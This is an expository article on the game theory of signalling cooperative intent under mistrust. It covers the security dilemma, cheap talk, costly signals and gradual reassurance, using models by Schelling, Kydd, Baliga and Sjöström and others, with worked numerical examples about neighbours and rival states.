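# Signalling cooperative intent when goals cannot be verified, and how such signals are misread

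## Why a party that cannot check motives may misread a friendly act

A party signals cooperative intent when it tries to show another, through an act or message, that it wants to cooperate. Parties need to do this when both would gain from working together but neither can verify what the other wants, as with rival states, business partners or neighbours after a quarrel. Economists and political scientists study the problem mainly through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, a gesture means any act or message meant to signal cooperative intent. Sincere gestures often fail, and they can fail even when the receiver is neither foolish nor biased.

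Suppose two neighbours have fallen out over the line between their gardens. One of them, hoping to end the quarrel, trims the whole of the shared hedge while the other is away. The other comes home and finds that somebody has cut the hedge along the disputed line. It could be a favour, or it could be the first step in moving the hedge. Only the neighbour who trimmed it knows which, so the other has to judge from the cut hedge and an opinion of that neighbour formed during the quarrel.

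### The game

In the standard model, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting means doing anything aggressive or self-protective that leaves a cooperating partner worse off. Each player is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, or hostile, preferring to exploit. Players know their own type but can only guess the other's.

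| What happens | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.5 |
| The player defects and the other cooperates (exploiting) | 0.5 | 1 |
| The player cooperates and the other defects (being exploited) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The four numbers in the benign column come from *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used them to study why two sides who both want peace might still shoot. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses double the numbers in both columns, which makes no difference because only the comparisons between them matter.

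A hostile player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.5; against a defector, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −0.5. Two hostile players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both defect although each would get more if both cooperated.

A benign player does best by matching the other's move. When two benign players meet, they are in a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. All the hunters prefer stag, but Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave several plausible reasons a hunter might still expect a companion to leave: the companion might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might doubt another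 member of the party. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because a hunter who talks about desertion looks like one who is preparing to desert.

### How much mistrust cooperation can survive

Trust, written t, is the probability one player gives to the other being benign. Mistrust, written μ, is the probability it gives to the other being hostile, so μ = 1 − t. Take a benign player who expects a benign opponent to cooperate and a hostile one to defect. Its expected payoffs are:

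Cooperate: (1 − μ) × 1 + μ × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5μ

Defect: (1 − μ) × 0.5 + μ × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5μ

For a benign player, cooperating is at least as good as not cooperating when 1 − 1.5μ ≥ 0.5 − 0.5μ, which simplifies to μ ≤ 0.5. This means the player must think the other is no more likely to be hostile than benign.

For other payoffs, keep mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, and write g for the payoff from exploiting and l for the loss from being exploited. The same comparison becomes (1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g, or

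μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive this cutoff for both players. It compares the 1 − g that a benign player forgoes by defecting against a cooperator with the l it loses by cooperating with a defector. In a footnote, Schelling described the condition as a bet between those two mistakes, which means the odds of hostility must not exceed (1 − g) / l. With the table's numbers, that is 0.5 / 0.5, or even odds.

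Two benign players can fail this test and fight even if only one of them mistrusts the other. Suppose Ann and Ben are both benign, and Ben is certain that Ann is, but Ann puts the chance that Ben is hostile at 0.6. Cooperating is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to her and defecting 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so she defects. Ben knows what she thinks of him and can do the same sum, so he expects her to defect. He would then get −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he defects too. Each ends with 0, when each could have had 1 if both had cooperated.

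This is the security dilemma, in which parties who would prefer peace act aggressively because each fears the other is hostile. (Ben's case is less direct, because he worries about Ann's fear.) Jervis used the term slightly more narrowly, to mean that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off. British ministers saw the danger in Germany's fleet but often overlooked how their own looked to Germany.

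Low mistrust does not guarantee peace either. If each player expects the other to defect, both do best by defecting, even if both are benign and each is confident that the other is too. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player gains by changing its move alone. Mutual cooperation between benign players is also an equilibrium, but only when both players' mistrust is at or below the threshold.

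The level of mistrust a party can tolerate depends on the stakes, and Jervis thought the loss from being exploited mattered most. In the formula, a larger l pushes this level towards zero. A hunter in the stag hunt who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts the others and prefers venison. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before responding. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' internal affairs, which made it a threat to them.

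Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might, or because the other might think he is about to. Schelling tested whether these layers of suspicion build up until somebody fires by giving each player a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when he should not. For players who calculate, the danger stays at its base level until one player's chance of attacking passes one half, and then attack becomes certain. With a chance of 0.2 on each side, holding fire is worth 0.64 and shooting 0.4, so both hold. At 0.8 on each side, holding fire is worth 0.04 and shooting 0.1, so both shoot.

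That sharp edge comes partly from the simple set-up. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) lets players differ by degrees in how much aggression costs them. A few would attack whatever the other did. Players just short of that point slightly prefer peace, but the small chance of meeting one of those few is enough to make them attack. The next most peaceful group then has more attackers to fear, so it attacks too, and so on up the scale. Unless some players would hold back even if they were certain to be attacked, everyone ends up attacking, although nearly all of them would have preferred peace. A game with only two types has no players who are this close to attacking, so it tends to understate how much harm a few hostile parties can do.

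### What a gesture can change

If Ann's mistrust of Ben is too high, Ben needs to lower it. The rule for how evidence should change a probability is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds of benign after the gesture = odds of benign before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the receiver thinks a benign party is to make the gesture than a hostile one. Ann's trust in Ben is 0.4 and her mistrust 0.6, so her starting odds that he is benign are 2 to 3. Ben makes a gesture that she would expect from 60% of benign people in his position and 20% of hostile ones. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 6 to 3 and her trust rises to two thirds. Her mistrust falls to one third, which is below the threshold, so she can cooperate. Any ratio of 1.5 or more would have been enough.

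Ann might instead hold a different view of who makes such gestures. If she thinks hostile people make them just as often as benign people do, the ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 2 to 3. If she thinks the gesture is a common trick, which 40% of hostile people would try and only 20% of benign people would make sincerely, the ratio is one half. Her odds then drop to 1 to 3 and her trust to 0.25. Ben has done the same thing, with the same motive, in all three cases. In the last case, his sincere friendly act leaves him less trusted than if he had made no gesture, even though Ann has made no error of logic. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on where she gets her ratio. One source is her group's norms of interpretation, the shared expectations about what an act means and who would perform it.

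In game theory, benign and hostile types "separate" when they act differently. If only benign parties ever make a certain gesture, an observer who sees it knows the party is benign. The types "pool" when they act alike, and an observer then learns nothing from the gesture because the likelihood ratio is 1. Behaviour can also fall between these extremes, for instance when every benign party makes the gesture and some hostile ones copy it.

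Cheap talk is a message that does not directly affect payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The standard worry about it is pooling, in which benign and hostile players send the same message. Both types do better if the other player cooperates. A benign player who cooperates gets 1 instead of −0.5, and a hostile player who defects gets 1 instead of 0. Both therefore have a reason to announce peaceful intentions, and if both do, the listener cannot use the announcement to tell them apart. Baliga and Sjöström set out this objection and then found conditions under which it fails, so it supports only a presumption against relying on words.

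A costly signal is an act that requires some sacrifice or risk, and that a hostile party would be less willing to perform. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using a setting without conflict. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but education demands less of able people, so a degree can be evidence of ability even if it taught the graduate nothing useful for the job. The signal works only if it demands more of the type that the sender wants to rule out.

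Cooperation itself can meet that requirement. Both types in the table lose the same 0.5 if they cooperate and the other player defects. If the other player also cooperates, the benign player is 0.5 better off than if it had defected, while the hostile player is 0.5 worse off because it passed up a chance to exploit. The benign player is therefore more willing to cooperate at any given level of risk. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this difference, and his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) made it the condition for costly signals to work between trustworthy players.

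### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

So far Ann has seen correctly what Ben did and has only had to guess why. She may also get the act itself wrong, and Ben may not know that she did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate these problems, which earlier writers often ran together. (Jervis, they point out, used "misperception" mostly for what they call mistrust.)

Mistrust, in their account, is uncertainty about what the other side wants or what it is capable of. Sparta did not know whether the leaders of Athens meant to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong the Athenian navy was. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the other side did, such as seeing a friendly act as an aggressive one. Sparta could have misperceived Athenian policy if a junior commander or an ally of Athens had behaved more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wanted. Misunderstanding is not knowing how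 the other side perceived one's own earlier act. If Athens enlarged its fleet as routine upkeep and assumed that Sparta saw it that way, while Sparta saw preparations for war, the two would interpret each other's later moves based on different beliefs about what had already happened.

A player can misread a move only if it sees the move before acting, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky have the players take turns. With probability π, the second player sees the first player's cooperation as defection, but it always sees defection correctly. Suppose π is 0.1 and the second player starts with trust of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 that the first player is benign. The first player is benign and cooperates, but the second sees a defection. A hostile player's move would look like this every time and a benign player's only a tenth of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1. The odds fall to 0.4 to 1, and trust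 falls to about 0.29. That is well below the threshold for cooperating, so the second player defects after a single misread move, even though it is benign and began with high trust.

A single misperception does more damage when misperceptions are rare, because a player who expects few mistakes has less reason to doubt what it thinks it saw. If π were 0.4 instead, the second player would allow for the likelihood of a mistake, its trust would fall only to about 0.62, and it would still cooperate.

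Taking turns also lets the first player cooperate despite greater mistrust, because the second player can see the first move before responding. If the second player answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, the first cannot exploit it, and defecting earns 0. When cooperation is misperceived 10% of the time (π = 0.1), cooperating earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 against a benign partner and −0.5 against a hostile one. The first player can therefore cooperate with mistrust as high as 0.63, compared with 0.5 when both move at once. This advantage disappears once cooperation is misperceived more than a third of the time.

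Researchers know much less about how often real parties misperceive each other than about how they come to mistrust each other, which a body of fieldwork has examined. One study that Acemoglu and Wolitzky review found that exposure to ethnic fighting in Uganda in the early 2000s lowered people's trust in others generally. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe their own view of misperception as speculation. They suggest it is probably more common between groups with little shared history or culture, and where actions are hard to observe, as in covert operations.

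Misunderstandings are even harder for the parties involved to notice. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans saw the trip as consistent with the existing arrangement over the island, but China saw it as a serious escalation. That same year, China's defence minister said that his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. American officials took this as an escalation, although China's position is that he was restating the status quo. In both cases, the side that acted could believe it had changed nothing and therefore see the other's reaction as unprovoked.

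A neighbour who trims a boundary hedge as a favour may get a solicitor's letter in return, because the other neighbour mistook the trimming for a land grab. The trimmer, unaware of the mistake, takes the letter as proof of having had a bad neighbour all along. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when such moves repeat, private misperceptions of this kind can leave two benign parties in a conflict trap, a lasting conflict in which neither trusts the other enough to try peace again.

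## Deciding whether words alone can reassure

Ben's easiest gesture is to tell Ann that he will cooperate. This is cheap talk, but a listener can still learn from it if the speaker would be worse off when the listener believes something false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, whose ability her employer cannot see. If able people are happy only in the demanding job and less able people only in the easy one, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that everybody wants it, every applicant claims to be able and the employer learns nothing.

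Even when talk could inform, listeners may ignore it. If the employer ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, the employer is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language, though rivals may not attach the same meaning to the same words. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

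### How much detail a listener can believe

Often the speaker would like to mislead the listener, but only a little. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reports only a range in which the truth lies. These ranges become fewer and wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

The payoff table has only two moves, too few to show this, so suppose that Ann has agreed to pay for damage to Ben's fence. Only Ben knows the repair cost, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Ann wants to pay exactly that amount. Ben wants £5 more, and Ann knows this. Each person's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual payment and the one they want.

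Ann cannot trust an exact figure from Ben, because he would add £5 to the true cost, and if she took £5 off to correct for that, he would add £10. But he can credibly tell her whether the cost is low (up to about £13), middling, or high (above about £47). Ann pays the middle of whichever range he names, so "low" brings him about £7 and "middling" brings £30. If the true cost is £10, Ben would like £15. Saying "low" leaves him about £8 short, while saying "middling" would bring him £15 more than he wants, so he tells the truth.

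| How much Ben wants above the true cost | Finest ranges he can credibly report |
|---|---|
| £5 | £0–13, £13–47, £47–100 |
| £10 | £0–30, £30–100 |
| £25 or more | £0–100, which tells Ann nothing |

The last row applies to a hostile party that wants to pass as benign. Such a party gains from the lie however hostile it is, so it would never prefer to tell a partial truth.

### Aumann's objection and a reply

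The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises fail in a stag hunt even between players who know that both are benign. A player who has decided to defect, perhaps out of nerves, still does better if the other cooperates. The payoff table from the first section shows the problem:

| Speaker and plan | Payoff if the listener cooperates | Payoff if the listener defects | Gain from a listener who cooperates |
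|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, will cooperate | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign, will defect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hostile, will defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three speakers gain, so all three say "I will cooperate", and the listener's trust stays where it was.

Farrell and Rabin reply by separating two properties of a promise. A promise is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to keep it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If the listener cooperates, a benign player gets 1 for keeping a promise to cooperate and 0.5 for breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. For a hostile player these payoffs are reversed, so the promise is not self-committing. Neither player's promise is self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that it therefore could not reassure the listener. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but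 suspected that talk would still help the hunters considerably in cooperating.

With the table's numbers, a promise can help Ann if her mistrust is low. Suppose it is 0.2, and she thinks even a benign Ben is as likely to lose his nerve as to cooperate. The chance that he cooperates is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which makes cooperating worth 0.1 to her and defecting 0.2, so she defects. Now Ben promises to cooperate. A hostile Ben would promise the same, so her mistrust stays at 0.2. But if she believes a benign Ben would keep his word, the chance of cooperation rises to 0.8. Cooperating is then worth 0.7 and defecting 0.4, so she cooperates, although she has learned nothing about his type. If her mistrust is 0.6, she would still defect after the promise, because even if a benign Ben were certain to keep it, the chance of cooperation would be only 0.4.

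### Promises in the laboratory

In an earlier paper, Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument was compelling if players chose their move before their message, but much less clear if they spoke first. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this in Barcelona with 252 participants, who played for money over ten rounds and changed partners at random. Each player earned 90 points if both cooperated and 70 if both defected. A defector facing a cooperator earned 80, while the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. Players who planned to defect therefore still gained by persuading their partner to cooperate, which was the motive to mislead that worried Aumann. Cooperating was also riskier than in the payoff table. It was the better choice only if the partner was at least 67% to 88% likely to cooperate, compared with 50% for a benign player in the table.

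In the versions with messages, one player in each pair sent a note stating which move he or she intended to make or had made.

| Version | Notes that promised cooperation | Promisers who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no note | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, note before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

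The prisoner's dilemma results make it unlikely that the stag hunters were keeping their word on principle, since participants broke nine promises in ten when doing so earned them more. Whether participants chose before or after sending the note also mattered, as Farrell had suspected, though results were erratic when they chose first. Two of the six groups in that version cooperated almost throughout, and two soon almost stopped. On the most cautious statistical test, Charness could not distinguish this version from play without notes. Schlag and Vida (2015) later modelled talk about plans and talk about past acts separately, though explaining a past act to a partner one will meet again is a further problem.

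Promises worked less well in other experiments. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages and compared two stag hunts. In one, a defector earned the same whatever the partner did, so nobody gained by misleading the other player. When both had promised to cooperate, players did so 96% of the time. In the other, a defector earned more if the partner cooperated, as in the payoff table, and players who had both promised to cooperate did so only 50% of the time. This is good evidence that listeners notice the motive Aumann described. Messages still helped in the second game, where players cooperated 42% of the time with them and 19% without.

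When Charness reran the second game with only one speaker, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. The gap might come from the number of speakers, the handwritten notes or the different participants, and Charness drew no firm conclusion. In all these stag hunts, players knew each other's payoffs. The experiments therefore show how well promises coordinate players who both gain from cooperating, but they don't test whether promises reassure a listener who fears the speaker is hostile.

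### Talk when a few parties are sure to arm

In the Hobbesian trap, that fear spreads from a few sure aggressors to nearly everyone. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, asked whether talk could stop it from spreading. In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to build new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of building. If that cost is lower than the gain from being the only one armed, a country builds regardless of what its rival does. Otherwise, it would prefer that neither built, but would build if it expected its rival to.

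Without talk, both countries may be certain to build weapons, however rare are the countries that would build regardless of what the other does. This happens if, for every cost of building c, the share of countries with a cost of c or less is at least c/d, where d is the loss from being the only one unarmed. At each cost level, enough countries with lower costs then build that those with slightly higher costs build too, for fear of being the only one unarmed.

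Now let each country announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before it chooses. One might expect the peaceful countries to say Dove and the aggressive ones Hawk, but Baliga and Sjöström proved that this split always ends in an arms race. A country set on building wants the other to stay unarmed, so it has no wish to give a warning. They found an arrangement with three groups that does work:

- "Very tough" countries, with the lowest costs, say Dove and then build. Saying Dove gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent.
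- "Fairly tough" countries say Hawk. They most want to match what the other does, and saying Hawk guarantees it. If both say Hawk, neither builds, because sure builders never say it. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build.
- "Normal" countries, with the highest costs, say Dove and hold back if the other says Dove too. Saying Hawk would involve them in more arms races.

Because the fairly tough countries identify themselves, two countries that have both said Dove each know that the other is not fairly tough. This leaves a gap in the scale of costs, which stops the fear from spreading to the normal countries.

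The benign column of the payoff table is one case of this game. Compared with mutual restraint, building lowers a country's payoff by 1, building alone adds back 0.5, and being the only one unarmed lowers it by 1.5. Suppose the 1.5 stays the same, the loss from building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.25, and the 0.5 falls to about 0.0022. Then only about one country in 560 would build regardless of what the other did. Without talk, both countries still build every time. With talk, under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, 90% of countries are normal, 2% fairly tough and 8% very tough. Neither country builds in 81% of pairs, and both build in about 5%. In the remaining 14%, a very tough country builds alone against a normal one that trusted it. As the gain from building alone shrinks towards zero, the chance that neither builds approaches 1.

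Baliga and Sjöström point out that wherever talk sometimes prevents an arms race, some exploitation is unavoidable, because sure builders would never choose to reveal themselves and so must sometimes arm against peaceful opponents. The model also doesn't guarantee that countries will settle on the good equilibrium. In another equilibrium, both countries refrain from building only about half the time, even when sure builders are extremely rare. The babbling equilibrium also always exists.

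They cite Hitler as an insincere dove because he signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one and did not intend to respect it. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the three strategies but do not test the model, since historians can often find a leader to fit each one.

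### When the doubt is about the situation

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a much more pessimistic result. In their model, two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack. If it does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, they are in a stag hunt. Each country gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the technology.

A country defects if its reading shows that conditions favour attack. A country with a slightly more reassuring reading worries that the other got a worse one, so it defects too. The same worry then applies to each higher reading in turn. More accurate readings do not prevent this. Even two countries that are certain they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, end up defecting, because doubt remains about what each thinks the other thinks.

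In the main examples, the result holds if a country needs a better than even chance of the other's cooperation before it will cooperate. A benign player in the payoff table needs exactly an even chance, so the result would hold if the loss from being exploited were slightly larger.

Acharya and Ramsay then added talk to these examples. If only one country can speak, neither ever cooperates, no matter how many messages the speaker can choose from, provided the number is finite. Acharya and Ramsay proved the same result when both can speak, with two possible messages each, but only for countries that need more than a seven-in-eight chance of the other's cooperation. They left open whether a richer two-way conversation could help.

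The two models differ in what the parties do not know. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country's cost is independent of the other's. Countries with different costs care to different degrees about matching the other's move, which is why some are willing to say Hawk. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both countries have readings of the same fact, and no group has a comparable reason to speak differently. A country that defects because of its reading still wants the other to cooperate, so it would claim to have seen a reassuring reading.

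It can be hard to tell which model fits a real case. Acharya and Ramsay think theirs fits the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure how far technology favoured attack. Baliga and Sjöström cite the Anglo-German naval race before the same war as an example of distrust of motives. If both doubts were present, reassurance about motives would have addressed only the second.

### Threats that cost nothing

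In theory, words should have no effect when both types of speaker would want to say the same thing. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, tested this with threats in an experiment where a defender faced eight challengers in turn. One defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting than by giving in, while the rest earned more by giving in. Challengers did not know which type they faced but could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges. After five repetitions without communication, defenders began sending each challenger a private message about whether they would fight. Later challengers could not see these messages, so a defender who did not carry out a threat lost no reputation for honesty.

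Both types of defender had reason to threaten, and they did so 91% of the time. Without messages, 83% of challengers went ahead in the first round, but only 38% did after a threat. Weak defenders also fought more often in the first round after making a threat. The deterrent effect was gone by the third round, and in later rounds challengers were slightly more likely to go ahead after a threat, perhaps because they could now judge defenders by their record.

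The main comparison rested on only 16 people, and the version without messages always came first. Tingley and Walter doubt that practice explains the result, because behaviour had changed little over the earlier repetitions. They suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game, or that some people dislike going back on what they have said, but they did not test either explanation. The result also concerns threats rather than promises. When Charness gave players a reason to break their promises, listeners cooperated after only about 9% of them.

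### A test for the sender

Before relying on words, Ben can ask whether a hostile party in his place would want to say the same thing. A hostile party would want to say "I will cooperate", because it gains 1 if Ann believes the promise and cooperates. The promise may still encourage her to cooperate if her mistrust is already low and she only worries that he will be too afraid to cooperate, but it gives her no reason to think him benign.

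How friendly a message sounds is a poor guide to whether it is credible. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players who are certain to build weapons avoid saying "Hawk" because it would put the other side on guard. Saying "Hawk" is also risky for an honest speaker, because it starts an arms race with anyone who has said "Dove".

A message can be useful even if some hostile parties would also send it. When Ann's trust is 0.4, Ben needs a message with a likelihood ratio of at least 1.5. If every benign party would send his message, it meets that threshold as long as no more than two thirds of hostile parties would send it too. If more of them would, he needs a gesture that hostile parties would be less willing to copy.

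## Choosing a costly gesture and how much to risk

Ben cannot make a gesture convincing just by making it expensive. Suppose Ann will defect unless he reassures her, so he burns banknotes in front of her. If she then cooperates, a benign Ben gets 1 instead of 0, and so does a hostile Ben, by exploiting her. Either would burn any amount worth less than 1, so Ann cannot tell from the burning whether he is benign or hostile.

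The cost that matters is the one a hostile party would bear if it made the gesture to deceive. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest sender need not pay anything. Suppose that instead of burning money, Ben signs a contract to pay Ann 0.6 if he defects while she cooperates. A benign Ben never has to pay. A hostile Ben who exploits her now gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 he gets by cooperating. He might well sign too, but he would then cooperate, so Ann no longer needs to know which type he is.

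### Paying now, later or only for a broken promise

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon named these two ways of attaching a cost to a signal. A sender who sinks costs pays at once and cannot recover the money, as Ben did with the banknotes. A sender who ties its hands pays nothing at first but will pay later if it breaks its word, as with the contract. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the two differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Separating these differences gives two more mechanisms, which Quek called instalment costs and reducible costs. Ben could use any of the four:

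| | The cost stands whatever Ben does next | The cost depends on whether Ben keeps his word |
|---|---|---|
| Ben pays now | **Sunk cost:** he moves his own shed back from the disputed line | **Reducible cost:** he leaves a deposit with a solicitor, who returns it if he respects the line for a year |
| Ben pays later | **Instalment cost:** he takes on the upkeep of the shared hedge for five years | **Tied hands:** he signs a contract to pay Ann if he crosses the line |

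Real gestures often combine several of these costs. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which helps to convince the ally that the United States would defend it. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost. Quek put the total cost of the infrastructure for storing nuclear weapons at existing European airbases at $384 million, and estimated that one base with 20 warheads would cost about $260 million a year to maintain. An ally that counted only the construction would miss much of what the United States was spending.

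One weakness of instalments, compared with sunk costs, is that the sender may stop paying. If Ben can dismiss the gardener after a month, his five-year promise may be worth only a month's wages. Quek observed that such a sender may also need to tie its hands, for instance by agreeing to a penalty for stopping early.

In Quek's experiments, sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when they were high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when low. A deposit, which is a reducible cost, may therefore suit a party that cannot afford much. However, Quek developed these mechanisms mainly with threats in mind, and friendly gestures may not work the same way.

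Yoder gives several reasons why public promises might not tie a government's hands as well as public threats do. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a threat of war, but if they distrust a rival, they are much less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to be kind to it. Experiments have found that breaking an assurance does a leader less political damage than backing down from a threat, or none. Allies might punish a broken promise instead, but only if the government needs them and they have other partners to turn to. Reassurance also usually has to last for decades, and a leader can't easily bind successors.

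To reassure a rival, states usually have to accept a real loss. They can cut their forces, pass up easy chances to expand, sign arms control agreements or buy defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. A hostile state dislikes these steps because they make conquest harder. But a benign state may dislike them too, since weaker forces leave it more exposed to its rival and to other states. According to Yoder, an arms agreement that weakened both sides equally would not prove much. To be convincing, it has to favour the receiver, which makes signing it more dangerous for the sender.

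Contributing to something that both sides value, such as an open trading system, avoids some of that danger, but a benign party may not contribute simply because a richer one already does. In the late nineteenth century, Britain kept its markets open while the United States protected its own. The British could not easily tell whether the Americans disliked free trade or were happy to let Britain bear the cost of it. The absence of a gesture can therefore be only weak evidence of hostility.

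### How much to risk on the first step

When no court can hold Ben to a promise, he can cooperate on something smaller first and see whether Ann does too. Kydd modelled this as a two-round game between the same two players. They move at the same time in each round and see the result of the first before playing the second. The second-round payoffs are those in the payoff table. The first-round payoffs are α times as large, so α = 0.5 halves the stakes and α = 2 doubles them.

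Each player begins with trust t in the other. Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, so the first round reveals each player's type. Suppose also that benign players cooperate in the second round only if both players cooperated in the first. This arrangement can last only if neither type would do better by switching.

Take a hostile player who considers imitating a benign one. Against a cooperator, cooperating in the first round yields 0.5α instead of α. Against a defector, it yields −0.5α instead of 0. Imitation therefore costs 0.5α whatever the other player does. It brings a reward only if the other player is benign, which has probability t. That player will be fooled into cooperating in the second round, and the imitator can exploit it for 1. The expected reward is t, so imitation pays only if t > 0.5α. Hostile players stop imitating once

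α > 2t.

A benign player faces a different sum. Compared with defecting, cooperating in the first round gains it 0.5α if the other player is benign and loses it 0.5α if the other is hostile. When t is below one half, the loss is the likelier result, and on average the player gives up

(1 − t) × 0.5α − t × 0.5α = 0.5α(1 − 2t).

In return, it has a chance t of reaching mutual cooperation in the second round, which is worth 1. It will take the risk if t ≥ 0.5α(1 − 2t), or

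α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

Both types expect the same reward, t, from looking benign, but a benign player gives up only a fraction of what a hostile one does to get it. Some stakes are therefore always high enough to deter a hostile player but not a benign one.

When t is 1/3, the gesture works if α, the weight of the first round relative to the second, is between 2/3 and 2. If the rounds matter equally (α = 1), a hostile player would have to give up 0.5 for an expected reward of 0.33, so it doesn't imitate. A benign player gives up an average of only 0.17 for the same reward, so it cooperates. If α is 0.4, hostile players imitate because they give up only 0.2. If α is 3, even benign players would give up 0.5 on average, so they refuse.

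| Trust on each side (t) | Hostile players stop imitating above α = | Benign players still cooperate up to α = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The common advice that rivals should start small applies only to deeply mistrustful parties, and even their first step can be too small. If Ann and Ben each have trust of 0.4, their first step has to matter at least 80% as much as the issue they hope to settle. If they are quarrelling over who owns a strip of land, trimming a hedge would not be enough.

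The minimum also rises with trust, because a hostile player gains more from imitation when it is more likely to meet someone it can fool. Once t reaches one half, benign players would cooperate in the second round even if they had learned nothing from the first, and the upper limit disappears. If the first-round stakes are low, hostile players then cooperate too and wait for the second round, where more is at stake. When t is below one half and the stakes are under the minimum, hostile players imitate some of the time, so benign players cannot be sure what a friendly first move means.

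### Too cheap to convince or too dangerous to make

Offensive realists are scholars of international politics who think that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so have to prepare for the worst. Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost invariably leads them to compete. Offensive realists object that reassurance faces what they call a Goldilocks problem, in which a gesture is either so safe that a hostile state would make it too or so risky that a benign state would not dare.

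Montgomery (2006) concluded in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If the weapons are distinguishable but defence has the advantage, hostile states also have good reason to buy defensive weapons, so a benign state has to make much larger concessions to stand out. Scholars had usually thought that reassurance was easiest under these conditions, because a benign state could show its motives by buying defensive weapons.

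Kydd replies that some range of stakes will work as long as any trust is left, though the range narrows as trust falls. Yoder and Haynes quote his later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where he wrote that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If they trust each other less, they only need to start with something less important. Yoder and Haynes point out that this is not refuted by Acharya and Ramsay's pessimistic result about two countries that fear an attack, because the countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model could only talk.

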